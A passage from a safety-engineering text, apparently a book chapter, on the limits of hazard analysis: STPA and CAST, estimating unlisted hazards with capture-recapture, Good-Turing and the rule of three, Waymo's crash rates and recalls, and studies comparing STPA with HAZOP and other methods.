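Nobody needs to diagnose the cause to use the temperature sign. The operators at Nanhai suspected ethylbenzene, while Shell's investigators settled on the hydrogen leak. Leveson's 2026 article attributes similar incidents at other Shell plants to the change of catalyst, but her earlier analysis names only Nanhai and is less certain about the cause there. Whatever the cause, the reactor had become far hotter than its designers thought possible, which alone would have required a new test under the record above.

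Managers at Moerdijk relied most on the number of leaks to measure safety, and they took a sharp fall in leaks as a sign that the plant was getting safer. But pellets can react with the liquid inside a sealed reactor without causing a leak until the reactor bursts.

### Where the cycle breaks

Incident reporting programmes miss the incidents people do not report, and Leveson expects them to have limited value by themselves. Reports also achieve little if nobody acts on them. Two years before the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, released a cloud of toxic gas in 1984, an audit found that many of its safety devices were inadequate or did not work, but the company did not make sure they were fixed. When the plant turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical cool, it also raised the threshold of the high-temperature alarm, which removed the early warning.

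Some changes are too gradual for anyone to treat as changes. At Moerdijk, operators based the restart instructions for 2014 on those from 2011, which in turn came from 2007. The original design book limited heating to 30°C an hour and required a nitrogen flow of 475 kilograms an hour, which helped to wet the pellets. Both requirements had dropped out of the instructions by 2014. The operators chose a heating rate of 50°C an hour from experience, and the nitrogen flow that night was 240 kilograms an hour. An alarm set to the book's figure would have sounded, but checking that operators follow a requirement does not test whether the requirement is right. Shell later calculated that the reactor needed about 1,700 kilograms an hour, so the same alarm would have accepted less than a third of the necessary flow.

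Software can change faster still. If the taxi company updates its software every two weeks and a full analysis takes six weeks, the version analyzed will be three updates old by the time the analysts finish. They can save time by recording which constraints and assumptions each part of the software depends on, as Leveson did for TCAS, and re-examining only those that an update affects. This works only for the connections somebody has recorded. Uber's decision to use one operator per car made the software's one-second braking delay more dangerous, even though the decision did not change the software. The company could also hold back each update until the analysts have finished, but that would delay fixes for known hazards.

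A fix can create a hazard as well. The designers of TCAS worried that its instructions might distract pilots during take-off, so they let pilots switch the instructions off and keep only the display of nearby traffic. A pilot who forgets to switch them back on loses much of the protection. The design assumes that pilots use this mode only during take-off or on final approach to parallel runways, and someone has to check that they do. At Moerdijk, an automatic device closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, which burns off waste gas. The device worked as designed, but closing the outlet trapped the gas that burst the reactor.

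### When to stop

Every fix brings new assumptions, so the analysis has no natural end and teams need a rule for when to stop. The simplest rule is to analyse a fixed number of scenarios. For its safety report in 2000, Shell analysed ten accident scenarios for the plant because Dutch law required ten. None involved the unit that later exploded, which Shell considered low risk. From 2001 the unit no longer appeared in the risk analyses, and Leveson reports that this gave safety managers the impression that it was relatively safe.

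A team can instead stop once it has considered all four types of unsafe control action for every command. Reviewers can check that it has done so, but only for the listed commands and hazards.

Under another rule, a team treats the list as probably complete once new scenarios yield no new safety goals, meaning top-level constraints such as SC-1. This is partly reasonable, because a search that keeps producing new goals is clearly unfinished, but new goals may also stop appearing because the team has run out of ideas. Between 1997 and 2014, Shell carried out four safety studies that covered the plant or its catalyst, and none identified a reaction with ethylbenzene as a danger. The 1997 study examined the unit, but not while it was warming up. A team using this rule would have grown more confident with each study, even though all four rested on the same mistaken belief.

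Broad hazards are useful elsewhere in STPA, but they make this rule easier to satisfy. The taxi team could write a hundred new scenarios in which a moving taxi hits someone, and all of them would lead back to SC-1. Having found no new goals, the team might conclude that its list was complete, even if it had written no scenarios about passengers stepping into traffic. Meeting the rule is more convincing when the new scenarios come from people and evidence the team has not used before, such as fire crews, another company's incidents or a second team working separately. Comparing separate lists can also give a rough numerical estimate of how much is missing.

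The taxi company has to stop analysing at some point and start the service, but it can keep updating its record of assumptions. If an accident then happens without any indicator warning of it, Leveson recommends finding out why nobody had chosen a suitable indicator, because the same flaw in the selection process may have hidden other assumptions that need checking.

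## Estimating what the list still lacks

Statistical estimates of how much a list omits use evidence such as the overlap between two teams' lists or the number of incident types seen only once.

A company needs to estimate what its hazard list lacks because most of its safety work concerns hazards already on the list. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that industry standards emphasise reducing the risk from identified hazards and assume that a human supervises the vehicle. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to handle hazards the company has not listed.

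### Known and unknown scenarios

The car industry's standard for this problem is ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers harm from a vehicle whose parts all work as designed, for instance when low sun blinds a camera or a driver misuses a feature in a foreseeable way. The older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020) point out in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development* that an analysis limited to malfunctions would miss hazards from poor performance and misuse.

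ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a taxi follows a bus on a dry road | Area 2: a taxi meets black ice, which its developers know it handles badly |
| Unknown | Area 4: a taxi meets something its developers never considered, and copes | Area 3: a taxi meets something its developers never considered, and endangers someone |

Developers shrink area 2 by improving the design or keeping the vehicle away from the conditions it handles badly. They shrink area 3 by searching for the scenarios in it, using road tests, simulation and analyses such as STPA. They can never show that area 3 is empty, so the standard asks them to show that the remaining risk is acceptably low. Marko and colleagues also call for ways to determine this risk with statistical confidence. They count a scenario as unknown if it could happen but nobody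 has tested the vehicle against it.

Area 3 differs from H minus L, the set of harmful behaviours that a specification permits. Area 3 includes unforeseen routes to a listed hazard, such as the events that left a woman under the Cruise taxi. But it leaves out harms like the stoppage of the Washington ferries, because the standard counts only injury and damage to people's health.

The length of a list is a poor measure of its completeness. Graubohm and colleagues describe an earlier project on an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder. The project's engineers followed ISO 26262 closely and generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios for this limited use. Many were duplicates, because different malfunctions can make a vehicle move in the same way. For example, a poor map, a bad steering signal and a worn actuator can each send it into the opposite lane.

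Graubohm and colleagues propose listing deviations in the vehicle's motion instead of malfunctions. The main deviations are accelerating, slowing or turning when the vehicle should not, and failing to do so when it should. With 20 traffic scenes, 50 malfunctions give 1,000 combinations to examine, while six deviations give 120. The shorter list may cover as many hazards, so any estimate of what is missing depends on what people count.

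### Comparing two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and checking how many fish in a second catch have marks. Analysts can use this method, called capture-recapture, on the lists of two teams that have studied the same system separately. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ hazards, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The first team has found two-thirds of the second team's hazards. If it has also found two-thirds of all hazards, there are 60 in total. The two lists contain 50 different hazards, so about ten would be on neither list. With numbers this small, the true number missing could be anywhere from zero to about 20 by chance alone.

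The formula assumes that the teams work independently, that someone correctly matches the hazards on their lists, and that no hazard is harder to find than another. The last assumption is almost never true. Suppose there are 100 hazards, but engineers could find only 60, and only a fire crew would think of the other 40. If one team of engineers finds two-thirds of the 60 and another finds half, their lists will again have 40 and 30 hazards, with about 20 in common. The formula still gives a total of 60, but the teams have missed 50 hazards instead of ten.

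Shared blind spots therefore make the estimate too low. If the teams divide the work, the estimate will be too high, because they will find few of the same hazards however complete their combined list is.

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since the early 1990s to estimate how many faults reviewers have missed. Hazard analysts seldom use it, but the lists of the two British military contractors that Caseley and colleagues studied show how it might work:

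| Stage | Hazards on each list | In common | Different hazards found | Estimated total | Estimated number missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the design phase | 45 and 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 | 11.5 |
| End of the phase | 40 and 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 | 0.9 |

On these figures, the contractors had missed only about one hazard by the end. But the estimated total also fell by about 20, perhaps because they had merged entries or changed their designs to eliminate some hazards. The method assumes that both teams study the same system, but the contractors' designs differed. Their common requirements and safety standard may also have led them to miss the same hazards, so the estimate of one missing hazard is better read as a minimum.

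A company can get a more useful estimate by choosing a second team unlike the first. If fire crews and engineers list a taxi's hazards separately, their lists will probably overlap less and the estimate will rise. With three or more teams, statisticians can allow for some hazards being harder to find than others. But adding teams doesn't help with a hazard that all of them are certain to miss.

### Counting the types seen once

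Capture-recapture needs two separate searches, but a company that keeps a log of incidents can make an estimate from the log alone. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking codes in the Second World War. If a log contains n observations, and f₁ of them are the only one of their type, then

probability that the next observation is of a new type ≈ f₁ / n

Suppose a taxi company logs 1,000 anomalies, such as sudden braking or calls for help, and 25 are of a type it has seen only once. The next anomaly has about a 2.5% chance of being of a type not yet in the log, because 25 of the 1,000 logged anomalies would have been new if they had arrived after the other 999. A company that logs 40 anomalies a day should therefore expect about one new type a day at first.

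This gives a team a number to help decide whether to stop searching, but the number depends on how finely the company divides its types. If "taxi blocks the road" is a single type, the first taxi to block a fire station will not count as new. The method also assumes that anomalies occur independently and that their mix stays the same, but a software update can change the mix overnight. Finally, it measures how often new types appear regardless of how dangerous they are, so a drifting plastic bag counts the same as a person trapped under the car.

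The estimate also works only if the log records anomalies as anomalies. When a taxi stops across a fire station's entrance, the log may show an ordinary stop, in which case even thousands of such stops would not change the estimate.

In fuzzing, software testers feed a program huge numbers of random inputs. They use the Good-Turing estimate to gauge the chance that the next input will trigger something new. Researchers have proposed related calculations for judging whether recorded drives include every type of traffic scenario. Hazard lists rarely record how often people have encountered each hazard, so a company would usually have to apply the method to its incident log instead.

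### Miles without an event

When the log contains no event of the kind that matters, the rule of three gives an approximate 95% upper bound on the rate of such events. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n deaths per mile.

To derive it, let p be the chance of the event in any one mile. The chance of no event in n miles is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. The bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

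e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

A fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the American average of about one per 100 million vehicle miles. RAND's *Driving to Safety*, whose abstract appears in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, made this kind of calculation and concluded that proving safety by test driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles. Uber's record on the Tempe loop before the crash was consistent, by the rule of three, with a death rate more than 500 times the national average.

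The rule is useful for unlisted hazards because a count of deaths includes deaths from causes nobody thought of, but it works only for losses that someone counts. It also assumes a constant rate, so strictly a company should restart the count whenever it changes the software or moves to a new city. A company that updates its software every two weeks would need a very large fleet to get a useful bound on any one version.

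A company could also apply the rule of three to its hazard list by checking each new incident against the list. If the list covers 300 incidents in a row, the company can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of such incidents come from unlisted hazards. Industry has long used the rule for driving data, but applying it to hazard lists seems to be uncommon.

### Many rare surprises

A developer might hope to make a car safe by driving it until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. Koopman (2018) uses two imaginary cars to show why this could fail. Both meet an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and both drive a billion test miles. They differ only in how many kinds of surprise there are:

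| | 100 kinds | 100,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between surprises of one particular kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds the developer sees in testing | All 100, about ten times each | About 1,000 |
| Distance between surprises after fixing every kind seen | Almost none remain | 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, about a thousand successful fixes make the car only 1% safer, because 99,000 kinds remain. Each is so rare that most will never appear in testing.

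The Good-Turing estimate can distinguish the two cars even though they have the same overall rate of surprise. Each car's log would hold about a thousand surprises. For the car with 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would be the only one of its kind, so the next surprise would almost certainly be familiar. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 would be the only one of their kind, which gives a 99% chance that the next surprise will be new. A developer who sorts the log carefully by kind can therefore find out early whether this way of working is likely to succeed.

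Nobody knows how closely real traffic resembles the second case. Koopman's slide has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", the statistical name for this pattern. In a blog post from the same year, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he writes only that such a distribution could defeat simple cycles of driving, failing and fixing. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) describes the long tail as a critical bottleneck in making automated cars as safe as human drivers.

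The example is pessimistic in assuming that each fix deals with only one kind of surprise. A broad rule, such as keeping clear of every object on the road, can deal with many at once. Koopman's post also recommends generalising from road data to whole classes of unusual situations. But the example is optimistic in assuming that every fix works and creates no new problem, which Waymo's experience suggests is often false.

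### Waymo's crash rate and its recalls

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company calculated that over about 271 million miles, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. That implies roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,026.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large reduction in crashes. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. A large reduction in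 one city might therefore be weak evidence of a similar reduction in another.

In the same period, Waymo's cars repeatedly mishandled particular situations. These are six of its recalls from 2025 and 2026:

| Filed | Vehicles | Problem | Remedy at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars hit gates, chains and similar barriers | New software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars drove past stopped school buses | New software |
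| May 2026 | 3,791 | A car slowed for floodwater but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | New software and operating changes |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No driverless freeway trips |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Cars mishandled manual traffic control at intersections | New software |

#### Closed freeway lanes

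NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted, lists 13 entries by its cars into freeway construction zones that spring. Six were in Phoenix, where cars drove past ramp closure signs. The other seven were in the San Francisco Bay Area, where cars drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to software that did not recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The company restricted freeway driving, and by 29 June every driverless car had new software.

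The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips everywhere. It called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" (quoted in Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

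Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 autumn incidents, so they add nothing to its crash rate. Even if each of the 13 spring entries had caused an injury crash, the reduction would have been about 81% instead of 82%. A crash rate averaged over hundreds of millions of miles can therefore hide a serious danger to a small group, such as freeway construction crews.

Eleven entries without a collision are also weak evidence that such entries are safe. The exact upper bound on the collision rate is 24%, so the record is consistent with nearly one entry in four causing a collision. The rule of three is too rough an approximation for so few entries.

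Even that bound assumes the incidents were independent, but the spring ones were not. One car entered a construction zone on 11 April, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake when they meet the same kind of closure, so the 13 entries may provide little more statistical information than three independent ones would. A fleet can also drive a long way without an incident and then have several in one night.

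#### School buses and police officers

The school bus recall shows how an update can make earlier data misleading. Waymo had designed its software to avoid blocking public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then wrongly concluded that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. The design had not caused this problem before the release, so an estimate from the July log would have missed the danger, however carefully Waymo had sorted the log.

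Waymo installed a correction in November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after the correction. In Koopman's example, each fix permanently removes a kind of surprise. The school bus and construction zone cases suggest that a developer may have to fix the same kind of surprise more than once.

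The recall about manual traffic control followed a collision involving a Waymo car. The car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Rivers describes the fault as failing to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the car moved because it had lost sight of the officer, its process model no longer included an order that still applied.

#### Known problems and new ones

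Waymo's record shows that cars with a low crash rate can still fail to handle some situations, but it is weaker evidence that many rare, unknown ones remain. Freeway construction and school buses are common. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo had already identified collisions with gates and chains as an area for improvement when NHTSA began investigating them. In the incident behind the flood recall, the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). These scenarios were mostly in ISO 21448's area 2 (known and hazardous) by the time of the recalls, and perhaps long before.

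The Good-Turing estimate for the six recalls depends heavily on how they are sorted into types. If construction zones and closed freeway lanes count as one type, four of the recalls are each the only one of their type, which gives a 67% chance that the next recall will be of a new type. If they count as separate types, the estimate rises to 100%. Six recalls are too few for either estimate to be reliable, but Waymo could do the same calculation with its full incident logs.

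Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, calls remote assistance the "unlikely hero" for rare situations, but wants the industry to take its effectiveness more seriously. A remote worker can recognise a danger that nobody has listed. Waymo's July remedy allowed more remote assistance after a car had entered a freeway construction zone. But some cars had not recognised the zones at all, and if a car detects nothing unusual, nothing prompts it to request help.

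## How well the methods perform in tests

Leveson and Thomas have little doubt that people who use STPA find hazards they would otherwise miss. Their *STPA Handbook* reports that in every comparison with older methods, such as fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP, STPA found all the causes that the older methods found, and more.

Leveson was more cautious in 2026, writing that there had been very few scientific comparisons of STPA with HAZOP and that the published ones had weaknesses, such as very simple test cases and STPA teams with little experience. If those weaknesses are a reason to discount results unfavorable to STPA, the same studies can't support a claim about every comparison.

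### A fire that a HAZOP missed

The comparison Leveson rates most highly is a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant by Jamal and others. Before the plant started up, a qualified team whose leaders had decades of experience carried out a HAZOP on the system that removes carbon dioxide. Independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, procedures and conditions such as "no flow".

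The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing cause was a missing requirement to cut off a supply of seal gas whenever a unit called the methanator shut down automatically. The HAZOP had not identified this requirement. An STPA team later analysed the same system, using only information from before start-up and knowing nothing about the fire. The team had less than half the people and time that the HAZOP team had, and its members knew the plant less well. Even so, it identified the causes of the fire and the changes that would have prevented it.

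The design of the two methods suggests a reason. A HAZOP team looks for departures from the intended operation, but here the gas kept flowing because nobody had designed the system to stop it. An STPA team asks, for each command, what happens if the controller doesn't give it. This can lead the team to consider the case where the controller does not close the seal gas valve when the methanator has tripped, but only if the command to close the valve is on the team's diagram.

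A real fire is a good test because neither team could tailor its analysis to it, but the choice of case favours STPA. Engineers normally deal with the dangers a HAZOP identifies, so the incidents that still occur are mostly ones the HAZOP missed. If each method finds 80% of dangers, and their misses are independent, an STPA team would still have an 80% chance of finding a danger that the HAZOP missed. STPA would therefore outperform HAZOP in four out of five such tests, even though the two methods are equally good. The opposite test would give a HAZOP team an incident from a plant that had relied on STPA.

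One plant is also a very small sample. STPA found the cause in the one case tested, but at the 95% confidence level, that result is consistent with it finding as few as 5% of the causes that HAZOPs miss. Five successes in a row would raise that lower bound to 55%.

The study also does not show that STPA finds everything a HAZOP finds. Leveson reports that both methods found common physical problems, such as a blocked valve. She does not say whether the STPA team reproduced the rest of the 436 actions, or how many recommendations it made.

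A developer of STPA probably co-wrote the study. Leveson's reference list garbles the names, but the pieces include "John" and "Thomas, P.", which fit John P. Thomas, her co-author on the handbook. The STPA team did not know about the fire, which reduces the concern about bias, but a repeat by people with no stake in either method would be more convincing.

### Comparisons without a clear winner

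In 2013 the Electric Power Research Institute in the United States compared STPA with several older methods for analysing digital control systems in nuclear plants. It reportedly concluded that no single method is sufficient. This verdict is much more modest than the handbook's but does not strictly contradict it, since engineers might want a fault tree for its probability estimates even if STPA had found every cause in the tree.

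Hassall and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for mining. In 2021 they held three one-day workshops, on driverless haul trucks, an automated underground coal face and a remotely operated coal processing plant. Eight or nine people from the industry attended each workshop and tried four methods, spending about 75 minutes on each. The two traditional methods were HAZID, a guided discussion of what could go wrong, and FMECA, a version of FMEA that also ranks the failures. The other two were STPA and SAfER, which examines the different ways operators might respond to a situation.

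All four methods produced similar information. This is weak evidence that the methods are equally good, because the same people used all four and always used STPA last. By then they had been discussing the system for most of the day and could reuse the hazards they had already found. They also had far less time than a real STPA analysis takes.

Participants rated the methods from 1 to 5:

| Method | Overall effectiveness | Ease of learning |
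|---|---|---|
| SAfER | 3.96 | 3.50 |
| STPA | 3.83 | 3.25 |
| HAZID | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| FMECA | 3.70 | 3.63 |

The differences in effectiveness are small given how few people took part, and the researchers had no follow-up surveys from the haul truck workshop. Hassall had also helped to develop SAfER, which came first. STPA was the hardest to learn, but participants agreed more closely about its effectiveness than about any other method's. They particularly liked drawing the control structure as a group.

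Hassall and colleagues recommend combining methods. A team would start with STPA's diagram, use HAZID for an existing system or an STPA-based FMECA for a new one, and then apply parts of SAfER. They also screened more than 600 papers on hazard analysis, kept 20, and found the comparisons between traditional and newer methods "quite equivocal", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that STPA did better every time.

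### Hit rates and the Matthews coefficient

Comparing methods by the number of hazards they produce rewards long lists, including lists padded with false alarms. Several researchers have therefore borrowed a scoring system from signal detection theory, which engineers first used to judge how well radar operators could tell aircraft from noise. It compares an analysis with a reference, such as an expert's analysis. Every possible entry falls into one of four groups:

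| | In the reference | Not in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| In the analysis | Hit (H) | False alarm (FA) |
| Not in the analysis | Miss (M) | Correct rejection (CR) |

The hit rate is the share of the reference's entries that the analyst also included:

hit rate = H / (H + M)

An analyst could get a perfect hit rate by including everything, so researchers also calculate a false alarm rate, FA / (FA + CR). The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four groups in one number:

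MCC = (H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

It is 1 when the two analyses match perfectly, about 0 when they match no better than chance, and −1 when each includes exactly what the other leaves out.

The same formulas can measure reliability, or how consistently people apply a method, if the reference is another person's analysis or the same person's analysis from a different day. Suppose two analysts each sort 17 causes of an accident into 14 places on a control structure and agree about ten of them. Comparing their analyses gives ten hits, seven misses and seven false alarms. They also agree about most of the places where each cause does not belong, which gives 214 correct rejections. The hit rate is 0.59 and the Matthews coefficient is 0.56.

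Counting agreement on all 238 combinations of cause and place would make the result look far better, at 94%, because nearly all of them are cases where a cause was correctly not assigned to a place. If the analysts sorted the causes at random, they would agree on about one in 14, and the coefficient would be about 0.

### STPA against expert benchmarks

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022) used this scoring in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* to compare STPA with two other systems-based methods, Net-HARMS and EAST-BL. They measured reliability (whether people got the same results when they repeated an analysis) and validity (how well those results matched a reference analysis). STPA listed the most risks, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them. STPA's longer list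 is useful if the extra risks are real, but these scores do not show that it was more accurate than the others.

STPA did better in a smaller comparison. In *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023), four analysts each applied a different method to an imaginary workplace where people do hazardous manual work, and the researchers compared the results with a benchmark. STPA had the highest hit rate and Matthews coefficient, and the second-lowest false alarm rate. Because only one analyst used each method, STPA's results might reflect the analyst's skill rather than the method.

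Benchmarks are also poorly suited to testing whether a method finds unanticipated harms, because the scoring counts a real hazard that the experts overlooked as a false alarm. An analyst gets a perfect score by finding exactly the hazards the experts found, so this kind of test cannot reward a method for finding more. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* notes that some of the false alarms in its test of Net-HARMS might be credible risks.

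### Thirty analysts and the Tempe crash

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) is the most detailed test of CAST. In it, 30 safety practitioners used three methods to analyse the Tempe crash, in which Uber's automated test car killed a pedestrian, and repeated the analysis four weeks later. Besides CAST, they used AcciMap, which arranges causes on levels from government down to physical events and draws links between them, and AcciNet, a newer method that attaches causes to a network of tasks.

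The researchers compared each person's two analyses. They then compared the second analyses of ten of the more experienced participants with one another.

| Measure | CAST | AcciMap | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same person, four weeks apart: mean hit rate | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Same person, four weeks apart: mean Matthews coefficient | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Different people: median hit rate | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
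| Different people: median Matthews coefficient | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

CAST clearly produced the most agreement between people, but the methods did not differ significantly in consistency when people repeated their own analyses. The study came from the group that had developed AcciNet, which makes a result favouring CAST more credible. But none of the methods reached 0.80, the hit rate the researchers had set as acceptable. Only 14 of the 90 CAST comparisons exceeded 0.80 when participants decided where each cause belonged on the control structure, and only three did when they classified the type of control or feedback failure.

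People using CAST agreed with each other about as well as they agreed with their own results from a month earlier, while people using the other two methods agreed more with their own earlier results than with each other. Disagreement between CAST analysts may therefore come more from each person applying the method inconsistently than from lasting differences of opinion. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison between people used a smaller and more experienced group than the comparison over time.

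CAST's lead is also less certain than the study's significance tests imply. Ten people form only 45 pairs, but the researchers counted each pair in both directions. They then tested the 90 comparisons as if they were independent, although all came from the same ten people.

The tasks differed too. Participants had to place 17 causes with CAST, 37 with AcciMap and 35 with AcciNet. The median hit rate between people at this stage was similar for CAST (0.61) and AcciMap (0.57). The scores differed more in the next stage, where CAST users picked a type of failure for each cause and scored 0.56, while AcciMap users drew links between causes and scored 0.27. Drawing links among 37 causes leaves much more room for disagreement. In an earlier comparison cited in the study, three teams used AcciMap on the same healthcare case and drew 15, 21 and 31 links.

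#### Sorting causes someone else has found

A more basic limitation is that participants did not have to find any causes themselves. The researchers gave them a list of causes, a finished control structure and a set of categories to isolate the effect of the methods. The study therefore measured how consistently people sort causes, not how well they identify them from an accident report.

This test left out much of CAST. Participants did not decide which controllers belonged in the control structure, work out why an action had made sense to someone at the time, or recommend changes. The researchers acknowledge that reliability would have been lower if participants had built their own control structures.

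The study's list may also have had gaps. The only official crash report it cites is the NTSB's preliminary one from May 2018, which came out a year and a half before the full findings. If the list left out the software's rule about discarding past positions, for example, participants could have sorted every item correctly and still missed one of the main reasons the car did not brake.

#### Agreement and accuracy

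People can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2021) had already compared participants' results with an expert analysis, using the same three methods. CAST results matched the expert analysis about as closely as AcciMap and AcciNet results did, so there is no sign that people using CAST agree more with experts, even though they agree more with each other. The researchers did not consider any of the results satisfactory.

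An earlier comparison did involve finding causes. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (Gonçalves Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2019) examined four independent analyses of the Sewol, a South Korean ferry that capsized in 2014, killing more than 300 people. The causes in the CAST analyses overlapped by 65%, compared with 38% for AcciMap. This result is more relevant to discovery than the Tempe result and also favours CAST, but four analyses divided between two methods are too few to show how much such figures vary.

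Analyses by different methods overlapped by as little as 8%. The researchers treated this as a measure of validity, reasoning that two accurate methods should find the same causes. The low overlap could also arise because the methods direct attention to different causes, or describe the same causes too differently to match. In either case, two companies that investigate the same accident, each with only one method, may get very different accounts if they choose different methods.

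### Whether to combine several people's work

Combining the results of several analysts can help when individual analysts are unreliable, as it did in the Net-HARMS test. But *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses adds false alarms as well as hits.

Both can be true. Suppose a system has 20 real hazards and 50 harmless features that an analyst might mistake for hazards. Each analyst independently spots 40% of the hazards and wrongly lists 10% of the harmless features. If a team keeps every entry that anyone suggests, the expected results are:

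| Analysts | Real hazards found | False alarms | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 16 | 14 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 20 | 33 | 0.36 |

The coefficient is considerably higher for three analysts than for one, but with ten it falls almost to the value for one. It gives no extra weight to missed hazards, even though a missed hazard could kill someone and a false alarm mainly takes time to check. A team with time to check 53 entries should therefore prefer the list from ten analysts.

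Real analysts share training and assumptions, so they are less independent than those in the example, and extra people find fewer new hazards than the table implies. None of these studies tested pooling on STPA or CAST. If much of the inconsistency in CAST comes from how each person happens to apply it on a given day, combining even two analyses by the same person might be worthwhile.

### The defence that the analysts were inexperienced

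Leveson argues that comparisons often pit expert HAZOP teams against people who are new to STPA and do it badly. This is a reasonable objection to the mining workshops, where most participants were familiar with HAZID but had never used STPA. It also applies to the Tempe study, whose participants had six hours of training across three methods. Only two of the 30 rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high beforehand.

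Inexperience explains less about the differences between methods in that study. Only eight participants claimed medium or high expertise in AcciMap and none did in AcciNet, so nobody had much of an advantage from experience. Different people's results still agreed more with CAST than with the other methods, and people who repeated their own analysis were about as consistent with CAST as with the others.

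Evidence that experts get much better results would strengthen the objection. The fertiliser study is the best such evidence, since each team included experts with appropriate training and more than ten years of experience with its method. But it had only one STPA team, so it cannot show whether a second expert team would have found the same cause. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* itself calls for a test with highly trained analysts.

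How well STPA works for inexperienced users matters because every company that adopts it starts with them. A method that works only for people with ten years of practice would be of limited use to a taxi company about to launch its first service. Leveson says that STPA has been cheaper than standard techniques in comparisons in other industries, particularly once people have training and experience, but that its costs still need to be compared with HAZOP's. A fair comparison would include the cost of gaining that experience.

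### What none of these studies measured

None of these studies measured the share of all real hazards that STPA finds. The hit rate of 0.57 does not mean that CAST finds 57% of an accident's causes, because two people can agree on the same incomplete list. An expert benchmark may also be incomplete, so a score against it has the same limitation. Applying capture-recapture to two STPA teams' separate lists of hazards could give a rough estimate of the share STPA finds.

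The tests also provide little evidence about STPA's first step, where analysts choose which losses to consider. Anyone at a fertiliser plant would list a hydrogen fire as a loss. The STPA team found a cause of such a fire, but this does not show whether they would have thought of a loss they had no reason to care about, such as the stoppage of the Washington ferries. None of the studies compared accident rates between systems designed with STPA and similar systems designed without it.

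Researchers could measure part of what is missing by planting known flaws in a design and counting how many each team finds. They would then know the correct answers and could test both methods on the same flaws. But they would have to invent the flaws, so the test would leave out any kind of hazard they had not thought of.

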